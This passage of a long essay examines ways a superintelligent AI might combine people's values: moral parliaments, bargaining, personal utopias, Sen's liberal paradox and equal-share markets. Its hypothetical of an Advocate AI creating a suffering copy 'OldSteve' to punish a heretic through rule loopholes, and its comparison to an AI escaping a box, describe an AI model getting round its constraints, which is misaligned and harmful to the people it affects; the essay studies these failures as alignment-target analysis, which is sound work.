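A deal must bind the delegates somehow, because they can gain by breaking it. Suppose all hundred have promised to vote for the earlier mixture of 60 per cent A and 40 per cent hybrid, worth 0.92 to A's supporters and 0.32 to everyone else. If C's delegate secretly votes for C instead, she has a 1 per cent chance of getting 1 and a 99 per cent chance of getting 0.32, or about 0.327 on average. A's delegates can also gain slightly by voting for A. If everyone breaks the promise, they return to the original draw.

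Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, offer a solution that makes each person's support conditional on other people's. In their method, MaxParC, voters rate every option from 0 to 100. A rating of 13 means "I approve of this if less than 13 per cent of voters don't." After the ratings are used to determine who approves of what, one ballot is drawn at random. Of the options that ballot approves, the one with the most approval overall wins.

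If all hundred voters rate the mixture at 1, they all approve it and it wins for certain. If C's supporter rates it at 0, one per cent of voters don't approve, so the condition fails for the other 99 and they withdraw their approval too. She then gets 0.01 instead of 0.32, so she no longer gains by breaking the agreement.

MaxParC uses a real draw, and its average satisfaction is lower than that of plurality voting. Heitzig and Simmons compared voting methods in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, with each voter's satisfaction running from 0 for their least preferred option to 100 per cent for their favourite. Average satisfaction was about 61 per cent under MaxParC, 57 per cent when one randomly drawn ballot decided, and 67 per cent under ordinary plurality voting. Most of the simulated voters preferred the results of majority methods, as members of majorities would. But under range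 voting, in which the option with the highest total score wins, the worst-off voter was often much less satisfied than the average voter. In more than three quarters of cases, that gap was at least seven times the satisfaction the average voter would have lost by switching to MaxParC.

### What a minority can buy

Arbital uses the parliament to reassure people who want animals protected that they shouldn't need to seize control of CEV, because a delegate can use most of its limited influence on one decision.

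As an example of the trade, suppose three delegates in a hundred want animals protected and the other 97 are mildly against it. The two groups also take opposite sides on four other questions. Each of those questions matters ten times as much as animal protection to the 97, and a tenth as much to the three.

Without a deal, the 97 expect a 97 per cent chance of getting their way on each of the five questions. The three offer to vote with them on the other four in return for all their votes on the animals. The 97 would gain three percentage points on each of four questions, or 12 points in all. They would lose 97 points on the animals, but that question matters a tenth as much to them as each of the others, so the loss is equivalent to 9.7 points. The three would lose 12 points and gain 97 on a question that matters ten times as much to them, which is equivalent to 970. Both sides prefer the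 deal, and protection wins by a hundred votes to none.

To make this trade, each delegate needs to know only which questions matter most to the person it represents. Nobody has to compare one person's feelings with another's, as they would when averaging.

But the three traded away chances that were never real. The majority would have won the other four votes anyway, because the option with the most ballots always wins, so it conceded the vote on animals to avoid a 3 per cent risk that didn't exist. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice the deception, but say that we can simply stipulate ignorance in an imaginary one. This stipulation is stranger for CEV, because it extrapolates people to know everything the superintelligence knows, yet their delegates would have to be ignorant of how their own votes were counted.

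Smaller groups can win less by trading. On the same terms, a single delegate in a hundred would have to give way on ten other questions to protect the animals, and one person among eight billion would have to give way on about 800 million. The woman who wants to hear a dead language in her village could still do well, because hardly anyone would mind granting her wish. The person who wants to sculpt stars would need everyone else to give up nearly everything they want, and has nothing to offer them that is worth that much.

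A minority also needs other decisions on which to trade votes. A 2014 online discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, begins with a case that has only one decision. Option A is vastly worse than option B under one theory, but a tiny bit better under a slightly more probable one. The parliament chooses A because the delegates who oppose it have nothing to trade. Participants suggested adding dummy bills that would never take effect, or having delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up.

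The order of votes matters too. If the four ordinary questions come first, the 97 can accept the concessions the three delegates offer and then vote against the animals. To prevent this, the three need either a binding contract or a vote on all the questions at once.

### The delegate everyone fears

A delegate can also gain influence by wanting something that terrifies everyone else. Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a parliament that represents every person perfectly and votes once, on which successor AI to build. A tiny number of fanatics regard everyone else as heretics and want them punished as severely as possible. They sincerely believe that heretics deserve this and aren't bluffing to get a better deal.

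A fanatic's delegate intends to vote for the maximum punishment because it believes that even one vote gives it some chance of happening. The heretics' delegates believe the same and are desperate to prevent that vote. All they can offer in return is to vote with the fanatic's delegate for a lesser punishment. If the heretics fear a small chance of the maximum punishment more than the certainty of the lesser one, their delegates make the deal. The lesser punishment then wins the real count by a huge margin.

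The lesser punishment can be almost arbitrarily bad, provided that the AI can think of something far worse. In Cederborg's example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. A later review of the post points out that the problem doesn't depend on such large numbers, since one sadist among five people dividing cake and spankings could be enough.

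Arbital gives a simpler calculation. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared with nothing. If the others expect a random draw, its value to them is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01.

Getting nothing is worth 0, which is better than the draw, so the 99 per cent would let the 1 per cent have the entire future in exchange for not being tormented. A harmless group of the same size would lower the draw's value to the others only from 1 to 0.99, so they would give up at most a hundredth of the future to satisfy it.

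More generally, if a fraction *p* of people want to cause the others a loss of *H* instead of a gain of 1, the draw is worth 1 − *p*(1 + *H*) to the others. With *H* at 100, this falls to zero when just under 1 per cent of people are haters, and half that many could make the others give up half the future. With *H* at 10, it falls to zero when about 9 per cent are haters. A single hater among eight billion people would need an *H* of about eight billion, which is possible only if there is hardly any limit to how bad an outcome can be for someone.

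If C's supporter in the running example instead wanted to use the stock to torment the other 99, at a utility of −100 each, the draw would be worth −0.1 to A's supporters and −0.91 to B's. Both groups face the same risk of torment, but A's supporters have a 90 per cent chance of getting what they want, while B's have only 9 per cent. B's supporters, a harmless minority, would therefore accept worse terms than the majority would.

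These figures are the most that the others would give up, and a hater might settle for less. Suppose he also wants all the resources for a project of his own. If he wants Hell no more than the project, a 1 per cent chance of Hell is worth as much to him as 1 per cent of the resources, and he should accept anything above that. The Nash solution would then give him about 2 per cent. If he wants Hell fifty times as much as the project, he won't accept less than half of the resources. His power therefore depends on how much he wants to do harm as well as on how much the others fear it.

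Someone who wanted the exact opposite of what everyone else wants would do worse than Cederborg's fanatics. No deal could benefit both sides, so his delegate would vote for Hell and lose 99 to 1. The fanatics succeed because they will trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of something milder.

Bostrom had wanted to stipulate that delegates don't engage in blackmail, according to a comment reproduced in the 2014 discussion. That doesn't solve the problem, because a fanatic's delegate only has to vote for what the fanatic sincerely wants, without threatening anyone. *Towards a New Democracy* (2005) had already described a milder version of the problem, in which a group that fails to reach consensus tosses a coin between two alternatives. A single dissenter then has a reason to block consensus, since the coin gives them an even chance of getting their way entirely.

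Among billions of people, some are bound to want to hurt others. The danger this creates is easy to overlook in the parliament's original setting, where the delegates represent moral theories that a single person finds plausible. Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that it would be surprising if one of those delegates wanted to hurt the others.

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection as more than enough reason not to use random dictatorship as the starting point for negotiation. He also wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Cederborg (2024) notes in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* that the flaw had gone unnoticed for many years.

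### What should happen if the talks fail?

The simplest fix is to tell the delegates truthfully that the option with the most votes wins. This takes power away from a few fanatics, but also from everyone else outside the majority. Cederborg imagines a united 51 per cent who think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49 per cent as much as possible, and who could do so without making any concessions. In the running example, A gets the whole stock even when the hybrid is available, and C gets nothing, as under averaging.

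Alternatively, the AI could do nothing if the delegates can't agree. Nobody would then accept an outcome worse than inaction, so the fanatics could no longer bargain for a lesser punishment. This needn't hurt harmless minorities. Under the Nash solution, C's supporter did much better with an idle stock as the fallback than with a proportional split. But someone must have the power to make the talks fail. If every delegate has it, holdouts can again demand an unfair share, and someone who wants only to see others suffer can block everything. Limiting it to large groups leaves C's supporter unprotected.

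One might also keep the random draw but let delegates vote only for outcomes that make nobody worse off. Cederborg replies that no such outcome exists for a large group of people, because anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make someone worse off. This assumes that at least one person has an objection that no other benefit could outweigh, which seems likely among eight billion people. Someone might, for example, find it intolerable for an AI to leave heretics unpunished, whatever benefits the AI provided. The parliament would then have nothing to vote on, so nobody, including harmless minorities, would get anything.

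Using everyone's worst available result as the fallback is no safer. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a view with very little support can win outright if the fallback is far worse for the majority and barely worse for the minority. That is the case with Arbital's numbers, where the majority's worst result is Hell, at −100, and the hater's is only that everyone else is happy. The hater who got about 2 per cent of the resources under the random draw, because he wanted Hell no more than his own project, would now get all of them under the Nash solution. C's supporter would get nothing if Hell were her worst result too.

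The fallback matters less if Hell isn't one of the options. Heitzig and Simmons assume that every option already respects the law and people's basic rights. With that restriction, a random draw can't select Hell, and C's supporter keeps her one per cent chance. But somebody has to decide what the restrictions are, and Yudkowsky refused to write such a list into CEV. Cederborg's own proposed fix avoids a fixed list by giving each person a say over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

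### One vote or many

Separate votes on separate questions can also make the parliament inconsistent. Newberry and Ord give an example in which three equally probable theories rank three options in the same pattern as the three diners ranked their pizza toppings. When the parliament compares only two options at a time, delegates have nothing to trade, so the parliament ends up with the same circular preference as the diners.

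Separate votes, like separate bargains, can lead to a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than some other series. The three delegates who want animals protected would lose all five votes if nobody could link the votes.

Newberry and Ord see this as almost a necessary consequence of avoiding fanaticism, in which an improbable theory takes over because it assigns enormous stakes to a decision. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that any approach to uncertainty must be reckless, or timid, or produce circular preferences across choices. In a parliament, a theory gets no extra delegates for assigning high stakes to every question. But as Cederborg's example shows, it can still gain power if the other delegates fear what its delegates would do.

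Combining more questions into each vote reduces the inconsistency, and a single vote on everything removes it. Delegates then make all their trades in one package, so nobody can accept a concession and break the promise later. Newberry and Ord consider a single vote intractable for a human decision-maker, and they recommend using common sense to decide which questions need a parliament. A superintelligence might manage it, and Cederborg uses the single-vote version to avoid the circular preferences.

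The whole future then depends on one negotiation. If fanatics dominate it, or a delegate bargains badly, no later vote can correct the result. Heitzig and Simmons point out that lotteries are fair on average over many decisions. Few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household. Tossing one for each everyday decision would be better, because less depends on each toss and the luck evens out. A single vote on everything is much closer to the single toss for who rules.

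A vote on a successor AI also puts small minorities at risk of being shut out, a problem that some participants in the 2014 discussion had failed to solve at two workshops. Delegates can propose a successor that represents only those who vote for it, so 51 delegates could permanently shut out the other 49. Believing that a random draw will decide the vote gives the 51 a reason to hold back, since they expect a 49 per cent chance that the others will shut them out instead. But if 99 delegates agree to leave out only C's supporter, they expect just a 1 per cent chance of losing to her.

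## What if each person decided everything within a domain of their own?

In a moral parliament, ninety-nine delegates can outvote the hundredth on everything, including how she lives. If each person has a domain, their own extrapolated volition alone settles the questions inside it. For example, whether you sleep on your back or your belly, a case from Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), should be up to you even if most people object to your choice.

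Rare self-regarding values do extremely well under this rule because it doesn't depend on the number of supporters. The diarist and the wearer of green shoes get what they want however few people share their tastes. The rule doesn't require comparing their satisfaction with anyone else's, and they don't need to offer anything in return. Yudkowsky argued against starting from individuals, but other writers have proposed building the whole future out of personal domains.

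### A universe each

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes an extreme version of this idea. He thinks it is probably impossible to merge everyone's values without sacrificing somebody's interests, so he would have superintelligent AI run a separate simulated universe for each person and keep adjusting it to that person's own extrapolated values. The simulation would be so detailed that nobody could tell it from the physical world. People could live in it as software copies of themselves, or keep their bodies, which robots would look after. A universe could be dangerous if its owner wanted that, and the owner could be a king or a slave in it.

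Giving each person a private universe would spare everyone a compromise and let people undo actions they regretted. If the AI running one universe failed, the damage would stay inside it. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of such universes. People could visit one another, or share a universe if they found a set of values that satisfied them all. A shared universe would suit each of them less well than a private one, so Yampolskiy wants them to have a "divorce" option.

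Yampolskiy admits several weaknesses. People with extreme preferences might try to sabotage other people's universes, or the physical world that runs them. Some superintelligence would still have to manage that physical world and allocate resources between universes, so the problem of combining people's values doesn't disappear completely. Living in a fake world might also harm people psychologically, and he suggests they should probably forget they are in one.

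He nevertheless calls his approach "strictly superior" for every possible agent except those who want other agents' values to be less well served. That exception is too narrow. The campaigner against green shoes wants nobody to wear them, but she needn't want anyone's values to be badly served. A plan that gives every admirer of green shoes a universe full of them is still a disaster for her.

*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) has a similar aim. Its name stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". Each person gets an Advocate, an AI that represents their extrapolated interests and builds their utopia. People can pool their resources to live together. A few universal ground rules forbid unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it, and the use of a utopia as a weapon. Minds created inside a utopia must enthusiastically consent to their creation.

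Roko, who writes online about AI and the future, expects separation to prevent most conflict. People who live far from everyone else need little policing, and hardly anybody pursues a vendetta against a stranger on another continent. He thinks most human conflict could become a much easier negotiation over how to divide resources. But he expects people to haggle over what rights they have over other people's utopias, and he admits he has no fully satisfactory answer.

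### The Prude, the Lewd and the book

Sen proved that preferences about other people's domains can make the rule inconsistent. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

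Prude would like nobody to read the book, but thinks it would do less harm if he read it than if Lewd did. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy corrupting Prude even more. Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book, and the collective ranking follows any preference they share.

1. If Lewd isn't reading, the only question is whether Prude does. That is Prude's decision and he would rather not, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
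2. If Prude isn't reading, the only question is whether Lewd does. Lewd would like to, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the collective ranking has to agree.

This is a circle, like the diners' preferences about pizza. An agent that followed it would move the book from Lewd to Prude because both men prefer that, take it away because Prude doesn't want to read it, and give it back to Lewd because Lewd does.

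The problem extends beyond this book. Suppose one person has the right to decide between *x* and *y*, another has the right to decide between *z* and *w*, and all four outcomes are different. The first person's ranking, from best to worst, is *w*, *x*, *y*, *z*, and the second person's is *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. The first person's right puts *x* above *y*, and both people prefer *y* to *z*. The second person's right puts *z* above *w*, and both prefer *w* to *x*, so the resulting ranking is circular. No rule can therefore give even two people one such right each, respect unanimous preferences, and stay consistent whatever people want.

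A second copy of the book wouldn't help, because Prude cares what Lewd reads. Econlib traces the paradox to this nosiness. If each man cared only about his own reading, Lewd would read the book, Prude wouldn't, and neither would want anything changed. World-directed values cause the paradox, and here they outweigh each man's wishes about his own reading.

The hundred people with one stock of resources have a less obvious version of the same problem. The stock is in nobody's domain until someone divides it, so suppose each person controls one hundredth. Everyone puts their hundredth into their favourite use, and C gets its proportional 1 per cent. Adding the hybrid as an option changes nothing, because a hundredth of the stock adds 0.01 to its owner's utility in their favourite use and only 0.008 in the hybrid. Yet all hundred like the result less than the earlier mixture of A and the hybrid.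 They care about how the whole stock is used, but each controls only one hundredth of it, and without trade they can't reach the mixture.

### Giving up a right that backfires

Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should lose a right when insisting on it would leave them worse off. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will use his own right and read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore waives his right, which removes one step of the circle, and reads the book himself. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a version of the story in which the two men agree to this.

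The deal respects their shared preference, but it makes Prude read a book he never wanted to open and keeps it from the man who wanted to read it. *pareto optimality ii* (2017) quotes Sen's objection to this "peculiarly 'other-regarding' social contract". Sen hopes people will read what they like and let others do the same. Somebody would also have to enforce the deal. Prude would still rather not read and could easily turn the pages without looking, so an agent that enforced the deal would have to monitor what goes on in his head.

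Under Gibbard's proposal, people who care only about their own domains never have to waive their rights. The wearer of green shoes, for example, doesn't care what others do in their domains, so nothing they do in response can make him regret using his right. Only people with world-directed values may have to give up control of their own lives.

### Rights as permitted moves

The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested treating a right as something a person may do, instead of a requirement that one outcome rank above another. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura defended a version of this view in a 1992 article, reprinted in Suzumura's *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007). Their main example, taken from Gibbard, has a conformist and a non-conformist who each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants their shirts to match, and the non-conformist wants them to differ. If each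 man's preference must decide between any two outcomes that differ only in his own shirt, every outcome violates someone's right. But if each man freely chooses his own shirt without knowing what the other will wear, it would be odd to complain that anyone's rights were violated.

On this view Prude may leave the book alone and Lewd may read it, and the agent only has to protect their freedom to do so. The circle disappears because the agent no longer ranks outcomes. But both men would still prefer that Prude read the book, so the conflict with unanimous preferences remains. Gaertner and his co-authors acknowledge this and believe the conflict persists under virtually every plausible concept of rights. According to Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung later proved that it can also arise when people describe and understand the same events differently.

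The outcome now depends on how people choose as well as on what they want. *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) gives a version of the shirt example in which both men wear white if each tries to avoid the worst that could happen to him. If each tries for the best that could happen, the conformist wears white and the non-conformist wears blue. Each man's preferences are the same in both cases, so no fixed collective ranking based on those preferences can account for both results.

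One could instead keep rights in the ranking but apply them only when no third option is available, which avoids the clash. But Pattanaik and Xu show that such a right becomes as strong as Sen's if the agent must meet one mild consistency condition, namely that an option it rejects in favour of another stays rejected whenever that other option is available. Domains of this kind therefore avoid the clash only if the agent's choices can depend on which other options are available.

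A list of permitted moves also leaves out people's motives. Pattanaik and Xu point out that an employer may dismiss a worker but not for her religion, and that most rights to do something include protection of this kind. A world of personal domains would need it too, because if everyone were free to refuse anyone's company, a whole neighbourhood could shun the wearer of green shoes until he gave them up, without anyone making a forbidden move.

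### Leaving some preferences out

Sen's own solution was to keep the domains but apply unanimity only to the preferences people want to count in a collective decision, which may not be all the preferences they have. In Suzumura's precise version, a "liberal" starts from a ranking that respects everyone's choices in their own domains, and doesn't ask for his preferences to count where they disagree with it. He never has to give up a preference about his own domain.

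In the case of the book, the two rights alone rank "Lewd reads it" first, "nobody reads it" second and "Prude reads it" last. If Lewd is a liberal, he still wishes Prude would read the book but doesn't want that wish to count. The preference for "Prude reads it" over "Lewd reads it" is then no longer unanimous, so Lewd reads the book. Sen proved that one liberal in a society is enough to avoid the paradox, provided that people's rights don't conflict with each other, as they did over the shirts. The liberal doesn't need to know what everyone else wants, since a well-informed umpire could work out which of his preferences to leave out, and a superintelligence would be well placed to do that.

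The two men end up with an outcome they both like less than another available one, and Lewd's wish about Prude has no effect. That matters little in Lewd's case, but under the same method a far more admirable wish about how other people live would have no effect either.

### Values that need other people

A simulation can make a world-directed value look satisfied without satisfying it. Yampolskiy's AI could give the campaigner a simulated universe without green shoes, and if she forgot it was simulated, she would think she had won. But she wants the shoes gone, not just the belief that they are, as Fred wanted the diamond rather than a box he believed contained it. People in other universes still wear green shoes, so her own domain doesn't preserve her value. The opponent of animal suffering is in the same position unless the ground rules protect animals everywhere. If they do, those rules,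 rather than her own domain, preserve her value.

Roko concedes that preferences about the whole universe cause difficulties, though he thinks they matter less to people than what they get for themselves, such as a private volcano lair. To give these preferences some effect, he suggests letting anyone block a computation planned in someone else's utopia by giving up an equal amount of resources. Both amounts would be destroyed, so he expects the two sides to negotiate instead. He also hopes that people who hate something inside the system would use this method rather than attack the whole system.

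The campaigner could now do something about green shoes, but only if everyone's domain were open to attack. Thomas Cederborg, who also raised the problem of fanatics in the moral parliament, replied that ten people who only want long, simple lives could destroy everything that nine neighbours own while giving up almost nothing they value. If everyone had an equal share, a 55 per cent majority could use 45 per cent of all resources to destroy the minority's 45 per cent, then use its remaining 10 per cent to hurt them.

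Roko answered that the system should ban threats, as most countries ban protection rackets, and that a majority so hostile would have stopped anyone from building ELYSIUM. Cederborg pointed out that neither of his groups has to threaten anybody, because they are spending resources they have no other use for. He added that people may do a cruel thing when they give up nothing by it, even if they didn't care enough to fight for it beforehand. I think he is right. Self-regarding values were safe because outsiders had no say over them, and Roko's mechanism lets outsiders gain a say by giving up resources that people with modest needs can easily spare.

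Some tastes require the participation of people who don't want to take part. A man who wants subjects to rule can have them if he is content with simulated characters that have no experiences. If he wants to rule his actual neighbours, or wants one particular woman to love him, he gets at best a convincing copy. That seems right, since satisfying him fully would require taking away somebody else's domain.

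The rule also fails some people whose wishes are innocent. The woman who wants to hear a dead language in her village can have a simulated village that speaks it. But if she wants to hear it from her real neighbours, they have to stay and learn it, when each could leave for a private utopia. One commenter on Roko's post doubts that anyone would choose to spend long with ordinary humans once they could have companions made to suit them. If the commenter is right, values that depend on a real community could disappear without anybody opposing them.

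If the simulated characters do have experiences, their interests matter too. Roko expects most people to want a utopia full of other humans, with themselves at the top of the hierarchy. His example is Reedspacer, who fills his volcano lair with devoted "catgirls". They consent to live there, but their lives could be much better. Forbidding Reedspacer to create them would deprive them of an existence they would have enjoyed, and make him unhappy too. Roko finds no clear boundary, so he falls back on informed consent plus some check on how much of each being's life is miserable. Consent does little to protect a mind whose designer also chose its desires, so the catgirls' protection would depend mostly on the check.

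Children raise a similar problem, because they learn what to want within their parents' domain. Roko quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who imagined an archipelago of self-governing communities under a single limited government. That government enforces strict laws on child-rearing and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities and how to leave. Under these rules, parents can't fulfill a rare value that requires their children never to question the family's way of life. They could do so only if their children's future choices belonged to the parents' domain, which would leave the children with no domain of their own.

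### Hurting someone from inside your own domain

Cederborg's main objection to ELYSIUM concerns a man called Bob, who doesn't want to hurt anyone. But he cares that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he believes an ethical AI must punish any heretics who exist. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's Advocate looks for a way to punish him without breaking any rules.

The Advocate creates OldSteve, the person Steve would have become under particular circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to exist, so he enthusiastically consents to being created. Nobody tortures him, but he suffers terribly, purely because of how his own mind works. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and is horrified. The Advocate can make many slightly different copies of OldSteve and keep them alive for a very long time.

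Roko first replied that this is a problem only if the Advocates are much more powerful than the AIs that enforce the rules. But Cederborg had assumed perfect enforcement, and no rule forbids what happens to OldSteve. Roko then suggested a "cosmic block" that would keep Bob's Advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Bob couldn't then ask for OldSteve, although Roko granted that the Advocate might create somebody similar and mistreat her instead.

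Cederborg thinks a block that thorough would do enormous damage. It would have to erase every memory of Steve, every conversation about him, and his influence on families and groups of friends. Extrapolating what people want is already hard, and deleting much of their past first would make it harder. The Advocate would also still want to punish heretics and could look for traces of Steve in its negotiations with other Advocates. And any block that stopped Steve from finding out about OldSteve would also stop him from using his own resources to end the suffering.

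One could add a rule against OldSteve, but Cederborg compares this to keeping an AI in a box when it is cleverer than the people who built the box. The builders have to close every gap, including ones no human could find, because the AI needs only one. Domains work much better between people of similar abilities, who can usually foresee what their neighbours might try.

### Who decides which preferences about Steve count?

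Cederborg would rather keep the AI from adopting the aim of hurting Steve. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* proposes changing the moral parliament so that a preference about Steve counts only if it is concern for his well-being or if he would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same condition protects everyone else whose values the AI extrapolates. A fanatic's delegate can then no longer vote for the maximum punishment, so the heretics have no reason to accept a lesser one. In ELYSIUM, Bob's Advocate would never adopt the aim of punishing Steve, so nobody would need a rule against OldSteve.

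The repair can't produce conflicting rights like those in the shirt example, because it doesn't guarantee anyone a particular outcome. Roko objected that influence over a single AI's preferences would cause much more conflict than control over separate places. Cederborg himself calls the condition necessary but not sufficient.

Some of the repair's terms need careful reading, since a fanatic who thinks pain will save Steve's soul would describe his wish as concern for Steve's well-being. Cederborg relies on a common-sense reading of that phrase, which would presumably exclude the fanatic's wish. The repair also gives no say to minds the AI doesn't extrapolate. Someone who wants to create new people and torment them for his own pleasure, with no thought of Steve, may have no preference about anyone the repair protects.

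The repair removes the ban on green shoes because the ban is a preference about the wearers that has nothing to do with their well-being, and they wouldn't approve of it. But it also removes gentler wishes, such as a woman's hope that her estranged brother will one day forgive her. If she wants this for her own sake and he doesn't want her wish to count, the AI has to ignore it, even if acting on it would only have meant arranging a meeting. Sarah favoured higher taxes because she values equality. The AI can count her concern for the poor, but it can count her belief that nobody should be far richer than anybody else only where the rich approve.

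Values about humanity as a whole are especially vulnerable. Suppose a few people want humankind to remain a single community and not scatter into private universes. If this preference counts only for those who approve, the AI can keep those people together, but a single refusal makes one community of all humankind impossible. Sen's approach would also leave this value out, because it conflicts with what some people choose in their own domains. Cederborg's test is stricter in the brother's case, since he can have his sister's hope ignored even if a meeting would leave him every decision in his own domain.

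World-directed values that aren't about people pass the test. The would-be sculptor's plans concern stars, so nobody can have them excluded on these grounds, although other people may still want the stars. If the opponent of animal suffering wants no animal to suffer, her wish is about animals and counts in full. But if she wants nobody to harm animals, her wish is partly about the people who would harm them, and they could refuse to let it count.

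## What if each person got an equal share of resources and could trade?

What someone can do in a personal domain depends on the resources in it. Someone who wants to live alone needs a whole planet, and the would-be sculptor needs stars. A simple way to provide these resources is to divide all resources equally and let people use their shares as they like, pool them, or trade them.

In the running example, each person owns a hundredth of the stock. Without trade, A again gets 90 per cent, B gets 9 and C gets 1. C's supporter gets her proportional share without having to win a vote or show how strongly she feels.

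Trade lets the hundred people reach the hybrid use as well. Someone who moves their hundredth of the stock to the hybrid loses 0.002 in utility, but gains 0.008 whenever a person with a different favourite does the same. If C's supporter and one supporter of A sign a contract to both move their shares, each gains 0.006. If all ten people outside the majority sign such contracts, each with a different supporter of A, a fifth of the stock goes to the hybrid. A's supporters then have a utility of 0.96 instead of 0.9, and everyone else has 0.16.

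The ten could ask for more, because A's supporters still break even if four of them move for every one of the ten. At that rate, half the stock goes to the hybrid, and C's supporter gets 0.4.

Several things could stop these deals. Anyone who signs can gain 0.002 by secretly moving their share back, so somebody has to enforce the contracts. The two sides could also fail to agree on a rate between one for one and four for one. In a single contract among all hundred people, C's supporter would do slightly better by staying out if the others went ahead without her. Two people with different favourites both gain from moving their shares to the hybrid only if they rate it above 0.5, and three people with three different favourites only if they rate it above a third. Below a third, no deal helps everyone, and the stock stays divided 90, 9 and 1.

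### When an unusual taste is cheap

An unusual taste, which is a handicap in a vote, can be an advantage in a market. Suppose a woman and a man divide ten near star systems and ten far ones. She values each near system at 9 and each far one at 1, while he values every system at 1. If each gets five of each kind, her utility is 50 and his is 10. If near and far systems have the same price, she can trade her five far systems for his five near ones, which raises her utility to 90 and leaves his at 10.

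She does better because he doesn't compete for what she wants. If he had shared her taste for near systems, neither could have gained by trading, and both would have stayed at 50.

Economists call the outcome of this trade a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. As Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen describe it in *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, everyone gets the same amount of artificial currency and buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, at prices where total demand equals supply. Nobody prefers anyone else's bundle, because they could have bought it themselves. Everyone also does at least as well as they would with an equal share of every good, since they could have bought that too.

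When utilities are linear, this equilibrium is also the Nash solution if the fallback is that everyone gets nothing. *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) credits this result to Eisenberg and Gale (1959). The Nash solution maximises the product of utilities, which is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. Giving a person a little more of a good raises the logarithm of their utility at a rate equal to the good's value to them divided by their utility. Each good goes to whoever has the highest rate for it, because otherwise moving some of it to that person would raise the sum.

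If each good's price is that highest rate, the prices of a person's goods add up to their utility divided by itself, which is 1, so everyone spends the same amount. Nobody could get more utility for the same money by buying something else. In the star example, the rate for a near system is 9/90 for her and 1/10 for him, which are equal. For a far system, it is 1/90 for her and 1/10 for him. Both kinds cost 0.1, so each person spends 1 on ten systems.

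The match depends on each person's goods benefiting only that person. In the running example, one person's spending on A benefits ninety people, and ordinary prices don't reflect that. Without contracts, nobody puts resources into the hybrid, whereas the Nash solution put half the stock into it when the fallback was to leave the stock idle.

The outcome also depends on the fallback. The man with the star systems gains nothing from the trade, so he might refuse it and bargain. If they start from their equal halves and use the Nash solution, she gets about 7.8 near systems and he gets everything else, for utilities of 70 and about 12.2. Each gains half of the most they could have gained. In a large market he would probably have to accept equal prices, because other people who didn't care about location would sell to her instead.

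### Who should pay for an expensive taste?

Under equal shares, people with expensive tastes have to satisfy them from their own share. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended this in 1981 as part of a theory he called equality of resources. He imagined shipwrecked people on a desert island who each get the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything the island contains. The division is equal if it passes what he called the envy test, which requires only that nobody would trade their bundle for anyone else's. The test has nothing to do with feelings, as Pomona College's notes on his theory explain.

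Dworkin used an auction because he thought a person's share should reflect opportunity costs. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explains these as the costs of denying things to other people. A taste is then expensive only if satisfying it uses things that others want. A whole planet that hardly anyone else wanted might cost far less than a small plot with a famous view.

The main alternative is to make everyone equally satisfied. In the earlier example of a hundred people with private shares, one person needs ten times the usual resources to reach the same utility. Averaging gave her about 0.1 per cent of the resources, and equal shares give her 1 per cent. To be as satisfied as everyone else, she would need about 9.2 per cent, which would reduce each other person's share from 1 per cent to about 0.92 per cent.

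Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, argues that Dworkin's rule penalises people for expensive tastes they aren't responsible for. He judges disadvantages by whether they come from choice or luck. He compares a patient who needs costly dialysis with a shopper who buys his food at Fortnum's, an expensive London shop, because he can't be bothered to walk to the market. Both need more resources than usual to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Cohen thinks making other people pay for the shopper's laziness would exploit them, whereas the patient's needs are bad luck.

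Many rare values would qualify for help on this view. Adler's two art lovers got their tastes in childhood and didn't choose them. Dworkin would allow compensation for cravings that people wish they didn't have, but extrapolation should already have removed most of those, and it leaves the values people endorse.

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, whom Cohen also discusses, thinks people have no claim to have their expensive tastes satisfied, whether or not they chose them, because such tastes are peripheral or idiosyncratic. If he is right, someone with a rare value has no claim to extra resources, but she can still spend her own share on it.

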